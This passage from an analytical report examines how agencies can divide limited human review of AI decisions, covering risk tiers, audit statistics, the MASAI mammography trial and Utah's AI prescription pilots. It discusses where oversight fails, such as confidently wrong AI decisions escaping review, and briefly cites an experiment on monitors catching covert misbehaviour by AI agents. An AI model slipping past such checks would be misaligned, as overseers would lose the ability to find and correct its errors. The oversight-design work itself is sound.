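The numerical targets for integrity levels are also clearest for random failures, such as a part wearing out. IEC 61508 handles faults in design and software largely through requirements on how engineers develop the system, because such faults recur whenever the same conditions do. AI errors often recur in the same way. A model that is wrong on 2% of claims overall might be wrong on every claim from people with a rare condition, and so give them no protection.

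Sorting decisions into bands creates its own errors. Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can give very different risks the same rating and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Suppose an agency calls an error likely if its chance is at least 1%, and severe if it would cost at least $10,000. One kind of decision has a 1.1% chance of an $11,000 loss, and another has a 0.9% chance of a $1 million loss. The first is both likely and severe, so it goes in the top tier, though its expected loss is only $121. The second is severe but unlikely, so it goes in the middle tier, though its expected loss is $9,000.

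Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe risks tend to be less frequent. That pattern is likely in oversight, because agencies already take more care over their most serious decisions. He also objected that a matrix can't allocate money well, since it leaves out what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. Ghanem's high and low ratings could similarly misplace borderline cases. An agency can reduce the problem by using numerical estimates where it has them and checking whether small changes in those estimates would move a decision to another tier.

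The people who assign risk tiers often save time or money by choosing a low one. Chambers reports that some companies' safety studies made optimistic claims about human reliability, sometimes because analysts worked at their desks without learning how operators did the job. A team that wants to launch an AI tool quickly has a similar reason to call the tool's decisions reversible, verifiable and minor.

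Splitting decisions among programs can lower their tier even if no one misstates a fact. If the agency with 1,000 decisions a year splits them among ten programs and gives each a target of one harm in ten years, each program needs only a fivefold reduction. Every program can meet its target while the agency as a whole causes one harm a year. The draft guidance that Frederickson reproduces avoids this problem by adding up all the events that lead to the same kind of harm before comparing the total with the company's limit. An agency should likewise set one limit for all the decisions that could cause the harm before dividing it among programs.

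Someone other than the team that benefits from a low tier should also approve it. In the Department of Energy's guide, the operations supervisor has to approve each exemption. Ghanem would record who allowed each expansion of an AI's limits. When a decision's classification is in doubt, it could start in the higher tier and stay there until the team produces evidence for moving it down.

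## How should a fixed budget of unassisted review be divided?

However many decisions an agency places in a high tier, it has a fixed number of hours for unassisted review. It can divide those hours in three steps. First, it sets aside hours for a short list of cases that must have unassisted review. Second, it sets aside hours for random audits, which are unassisted reviews of cases drawn by chance. Third, it uses the remaining hours on the cases where an hour of review prevents the most loss.

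The mandatory cases and the audits get review hours first because the break-even formula can't measure their value well. If they were ranked against ordinary cases, the ordinary cases would usually get the hours.

### Dividing a hundred hours

In this invented example, a benefits agency has 100 hours of unassisted review a month. Five cases on the mandatory list take eight hours each, for a total of 40. The list includes cases that a person has to judge for some reason besides catching errors, such as a claimant's right to a hearing. It also includes changes to what an AI may do and the reference answers for testing a new tool. The agency can add decisions with enormous possible losses if it has good evidence that unassisted people catch more errors in them.

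Audits take another 10 hours, which leaves 50. For each remaining case, the agency uses the break-even formula to estimate the gain from switching from assisted to unassisted review, then divides that gain by the hours the switch takes. It can leave out the reviewers' pay, because that would lower the gain per hour by the same amount for every kind of case and wouldn't change their order.

| Kind of case | Number waiting | Hours each | Gain each | Gain per hour |
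|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that the agency can't recover once paid | 40 | 2 | $900 | $450 |
| Refunds | 400 | ¼ | $50 | $200 |
| Audits of the agency's software code | 10 | 5 | Negative | Negative |

If 2% of grants are wrong, unassisted reviewers catch 20 percentage points more of the errors than assisted reviewers do, and each missed error costs $250,000, then unassisted review saves an average of $1,000 per grant. Extra false reversals might reduce that gain by $100, to $900.

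In 50 hours, officials can review 25 grants, for a gain of $22,500, or 200 refunds, for a gain of $10,000. The agency should spend all 50 hours on grants, though a manager who counted completed reviews would prefer the refunds. The code audits should get no unassisted hours even if some were left over, because in this example people find fewer flaws without the AI.

The estimates only need to be accurate enough to rank the cases correctly. Refunds would rank above grants if the gain on each refund exceeded $112.50, more than twice the estimate.

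The example also shows what the other two steps cost. Without the audits, officials could review five more grants, so the audits cost $4,500 a month. Without the mandatory list, they could review the last 15 grants and 40 refunds, so the list costs $15,500. Adding a sixth mandatory case would displace four grants and cost $3,600. Whoever proposes the addition should know this cost, though it may be worth paying.

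Fifteen grants still get only an assisted review. If nothing distinguishes them from the other 25, the agency can choose the fifteen by lottery, which stops anyone from steering a favored application away from scrutiny.

The agency could also have people judge only part of each case, as in the peer review study by Tan and colleagues. If reading just the evidence of need took one hour instead of two and kept three quarters of the gain, officials could review all 40 grants in 40 hours and 40 refunds in the other ten. The total gain would rise from $22,500 to $29,000. In a simulation, Tan and colleagues found that choosing different parts for different cases can help when the cases fall into distinct types, but it didn't help with their real papers.

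Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that ranking cases by gain per hour can go wrong when a single case would take up much of the remaining time. Suppose ten hours remain. One case takes six hours and gains $3,000, and two others take five hours each and gain $2,400 each. The six-hour case has the highest gain per hour, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would gain $4,800. When most cases are short, the problem is too small to matter.

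### Errors that a reviewer can fix

Many offices would start with the cases most likely to be wrong. Park and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on errors that a reviewer can't put right, and propose a different score:

review value = (chance of error × ease of repair × severity) / cost of the review

The researchers tested it on 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims, half of which they had altered to be wrong. No person reviewed the answers. A program ranked them and selected the top 20%, and fixed rules determined which of the selected errors could be repaired from the evidence.

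With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking by the chance of error left 60.5% unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. However, the first ranking selected about 43 repairable errors, while the second selected about 102. After repair, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the first ranking and 71.6% under the second.

The improvement came with worse coverage of severe errors. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by severity, the share left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668. This happened because the ranking multiplies severity by ease of repair. A wrong number scored 1 for severity and 1.00 for ease of repair, giving a product of 1.00. An answer that overstated how widely a finding applies scored 2 for severity but only 0.09 for ease of repair, because the evidence seldom shows exactly how to reword it. Its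 product was 0.18. In one run, the ranking selected 56 of the 60 wrong numbers and none of the 60 overstatements.

A benefits office that used this score might correct many mistyped dates and never look at a claim in which the AI had misunderstood the law. Part of the problem is that the study's score doesn't count stopping a wrong answer unless the reviewer also supplies the right one. An official who blocks a doubtful asylum refusal has protected the claimant, even if a colleague then has to hold a second interview. For oversight, "ease of repair" should mean how easily a reviewer can prevent the harm.

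The researchers also set the scores for repair and severity by hand. When they raised both ratings behind ease of repair by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888, against 0.881 for ranking by risk). Few agencies have an error rate as high as the 50% in this test. When only 5% of answers were wrong, both rankings left about 16% of the errors unreviewed, and the share remaining after repair was 0.632 with the ranking that used the repair and severity scores and 0.551 with ranking by risk.

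The study shows that the chance of error alone is a poor guide to dividing unassisted review. The break-even formula avoids this problem because it counts only the extra errors that unassisted reviewers would catch. The mandatory list can then cover decisions where errors would be severe and hard to repair.

### What ten hours of audits can show

Officials audit a sample of decisions to estimate how many errors remain in those that no unassisted person has looked at. Any single audit is unlikely to correct an error in the case it examines. If each audit takes 15 minutes, officials with ten hours a month can audit 40 refunds a month, so a sample of 300 takes seven and a half months.

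Suppose they find no errors in those 300. If the rate of errors they can detect were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit p after n clean cases comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

But auditors miss errors too. If they catch 60% of errors, a detectable rate of 1% means a true rate of 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%.

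| Clean cases in a row | Upper limit on errors that auditors can detect | Upper limit on all errors, if auditors catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The 60% usually has to be estimated from planted errors. If those are easier to spot than real ones, the true limit is higher than the table shows.

Confirming that a sample is clean also takes more work than reading its 300 files. If auditors object to 4% of sound decisions, they will raise about 12 mistaken objections, and a panel has to settle each one before the agency can call the sample clean.

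Each kind of decision needs its own sample, because finding no errors in refunds is not evidence that grants are also free of errors. With ten hours a month, officials could audit only five grants, so auditing 300 would take five years. For kinds of decisions that are few in number and slow to audit, an agency has to rely on the mandatory list and on planted errors.

Within one kind of decision, Jarmak recommends sampling more heavily where the automated check is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the actual mix of cases. Suppose 90% of refunds are routine and 10% are unusual, and auditors read 150 of each. They find one error among the routine refunds and nine among the unusual ones. The raw error rate is 10 in 300, or 3.3%, almost three times the weighted rate of 1.2%.

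Reserving ten hours for audits is a judgment, but the agency can check whether it is reasonable. The audits take time from unassisted grant reviews that would gain $54,000 a year. Suppose the audits show that refunds contain far more errors than expected, so that an unassisted refund review gains $200 instead of $50. Moving the 50 hours from grants to refunds would then gain an extra $17,500 a month, or $210,000 over a year. The reserve is worthwhile if a year of audits has better than about a one in four chance of leading to a change that valuable.

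### When the AI assigns the tiers

An agency with thousands of cases will be tempted to let the AI decide which ones people see. Some evidence supports concentrating human effort this way. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the cases that automated monitors had flagged. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this detected about 15% more covert misbehavior by AI agents than having people oversee everything.

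When the AI is wrong but confident, it puts the case in the bottom tier, where nobody reviews it. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and sends people the 1,000 it is least sure about, which contain 120 of the errors. Officials who catch 60% of those find 72, or 36% of all the errors. Even perfect officials would find only 120. The agency's records would show 72 errors in the top tier and none anywhere else, so the sorting would appear to have worked perfectly even though it hadn't.

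The errors an AI makes confidently can be a large share of all its errors. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, sending people the sentences on which the AI was least confident improved overall accuracy. But judging from the published figures, the AI made about 125 of its 236 errors on the other sentences, which people would not have seen.

Using the same AI to assign claims to tiers and to assist officials makes this worse. If the AI doesn't detect that a medical record is incomplete, it will propose the wrong rating, present that rating to the official as well supported, and classify the claim as routine.

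Random audits address the problem because the selection doesn't depend on the AI's assessments. In the example, if auditors catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they check, auditing 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed decisions would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one error. That wouldn't help most of the people affected by the other errors, but the agency would learn that its bottom tier wasn't safe and could look for the cause.

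The agency can also assign decisions to tiers by type, so that every unrecoverable grant above a certain sum goes to the same tier however sure the AI is. The type has to depend on facts the AI doesn't supply. The size of a payment qualifies because the payment system records it, but "claims involving torture" doesn't if an AI decides which interviews mention torture.

The AI's judgment can still be useful if it can raise a case above the tier that its type requires but never lower it below that tier. The agency should hide the AI's flag from the official who gets the case.

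### Mammograms sorted by AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could assign breast cancer screenings to tiers of human review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research.

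*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with the AI to 18% more, but the result narrowly met the trial's goal of ruling out a 20% increase. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

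Radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas of the images, so their readings were assisted. Radiologists in the comparison group worked without AI. The trial therefore compared a smaller amount of assisted reading with a larger amount of unassisted reading, and the assisted reading did at least as well. This is good evidence against insisting on unassisted double reading of mammograms, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the sorting or from the marks.

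MASAI also avoided the worst danger of AI-assigned tiers, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The AI's score determined only whether a mammogram got a second reader. The trial therefore doesn't support letting an AI close a benefits agency's low-risk claims by itself.

Other data suggest why that minimum matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the AI that MASAI used. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these missed cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Some may not yet have been visible to any reader. Still, the newer version improved only on the cancers that people were already finding, so an agency shouldn't assume that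 a better model will fix how it assigns cases to tiers.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists worked unassisted, without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A case with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

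An office that now pays two people to check each case may find it more useful to replace one of them with an AI and keep the other from seeing the AI's answer. This saves about half the reading time before the joint discussions, and every case still gets one unassisted review.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah instead gives the most review to the earliest cases. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after it is made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

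The pilot's scope is narrow, since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot lasts a year. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and requires both the company and the state to sign any change to the safety plan.

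An earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

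These reviews are assisted, because the physician starts from a prescription the AI has already written. According to a presentation by the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But if the clinicians had all seen the AI's recommendation first, it may have made them more likely to give the same answer, which would raise their agreement with both the AI and one another. A better test would have some physicians write a prescription from the patient's answers alone and compare it with the AI's.

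The patient counts also provide less assurance than they may seem to. If a physician found no errors in the first 100 patients, the rate of detectable errors could be almost 3%, and if there were none in the first 500, it could be 0.6%. If assisted physicians catch only 40% of errors, the total error rate could be as high as about 7.4% after 100 patients and 1.5% after 500. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500.

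For acne creams, such limits may well be acceptable, because most mistakes do little harm and patients can stop using the product. The same counts would be far too low for drugs that can kill. Utah partly addresses this by assigning tiers according to the type of decision. Doctronic's AI may not renew controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment plan, however confident it is.

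The AI also has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. In another Utah pilot, signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy trigger immediate review by a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Both rules can only add human review, as they should, but they work only if the AI recognizes these cases. Reviewers could measure how often it misses them by judging a random sample of the cases it didn't pass on, without seeing its answers.

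### When to move a decision to another tier

Utah ties its phases to patient counts and a general safety requirement. An agency should also say in advance which events will increase or reduce human review of a type of decision.

| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Audits find more errors than the tier allows | Moves that kind of decision up |
| One error causes serious, lasting harm | Moves it up immediately, then investigates |
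| The model, its instructions, the rules or the mix of cases changes | Returns it to the higher tier until a new sample is clean |
| A backup fails its test, or a delay before decisions take effect is removed | Treats the decision as irreversible |
| A sample of the planned size is clean, and the auditors have caught enough planted errors | Moves it down one tier |
| Unassisted reviewers catch no more planted errors than assisted ones | Switches it to assisted review, unless it is mandatory for another reason |

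The allowed number of errors must allow for chance. If an agency tolerates a detectable error rate of 1%, it should expect about three errors in 300 cases. Seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time at that rate, so seven is a reasonable trigger for moving up. But a single error that sends someone back to a country where they face torture should be enough to trigger the move.

A sample can also look clean by luck. Say 3% of decisions are wrong and auditors catch 60% of the errors. They then have about a 16% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 100. A team that wants less review and tries again every quarter has about an even chance of getting a clean sample within a year. To prevent this, the agency should set the sample size beforehand and count the failed attempts along with the clean one.

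Jarmak would widen an AI agent's authority one step at a time within one class of action, and would not count evidence from one class towards another. A flawless record on refunds therefore wouldn't help the AI get more freedom with grants. Utah reduced Doctronic's authority in a similarly narrow way when it removed one drug from its list and left the others.

The agency should also publish the changes. The Utah Department of Commerce, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, expects companies in its pilots to disclose their current phase and the dates they moved between phases. Outsiders can then ask what evidence justified each move.

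When a kind of decision moves to a higher tier, the hours to review it must be taken from other reviews. In the example, they should come from the grants and refunds with the lowest gain per hour. The audit reserve will be the easiest to cut because no applicant is waiting for an audit, but without it the agency would stop learning whether its lower tiers are safe.
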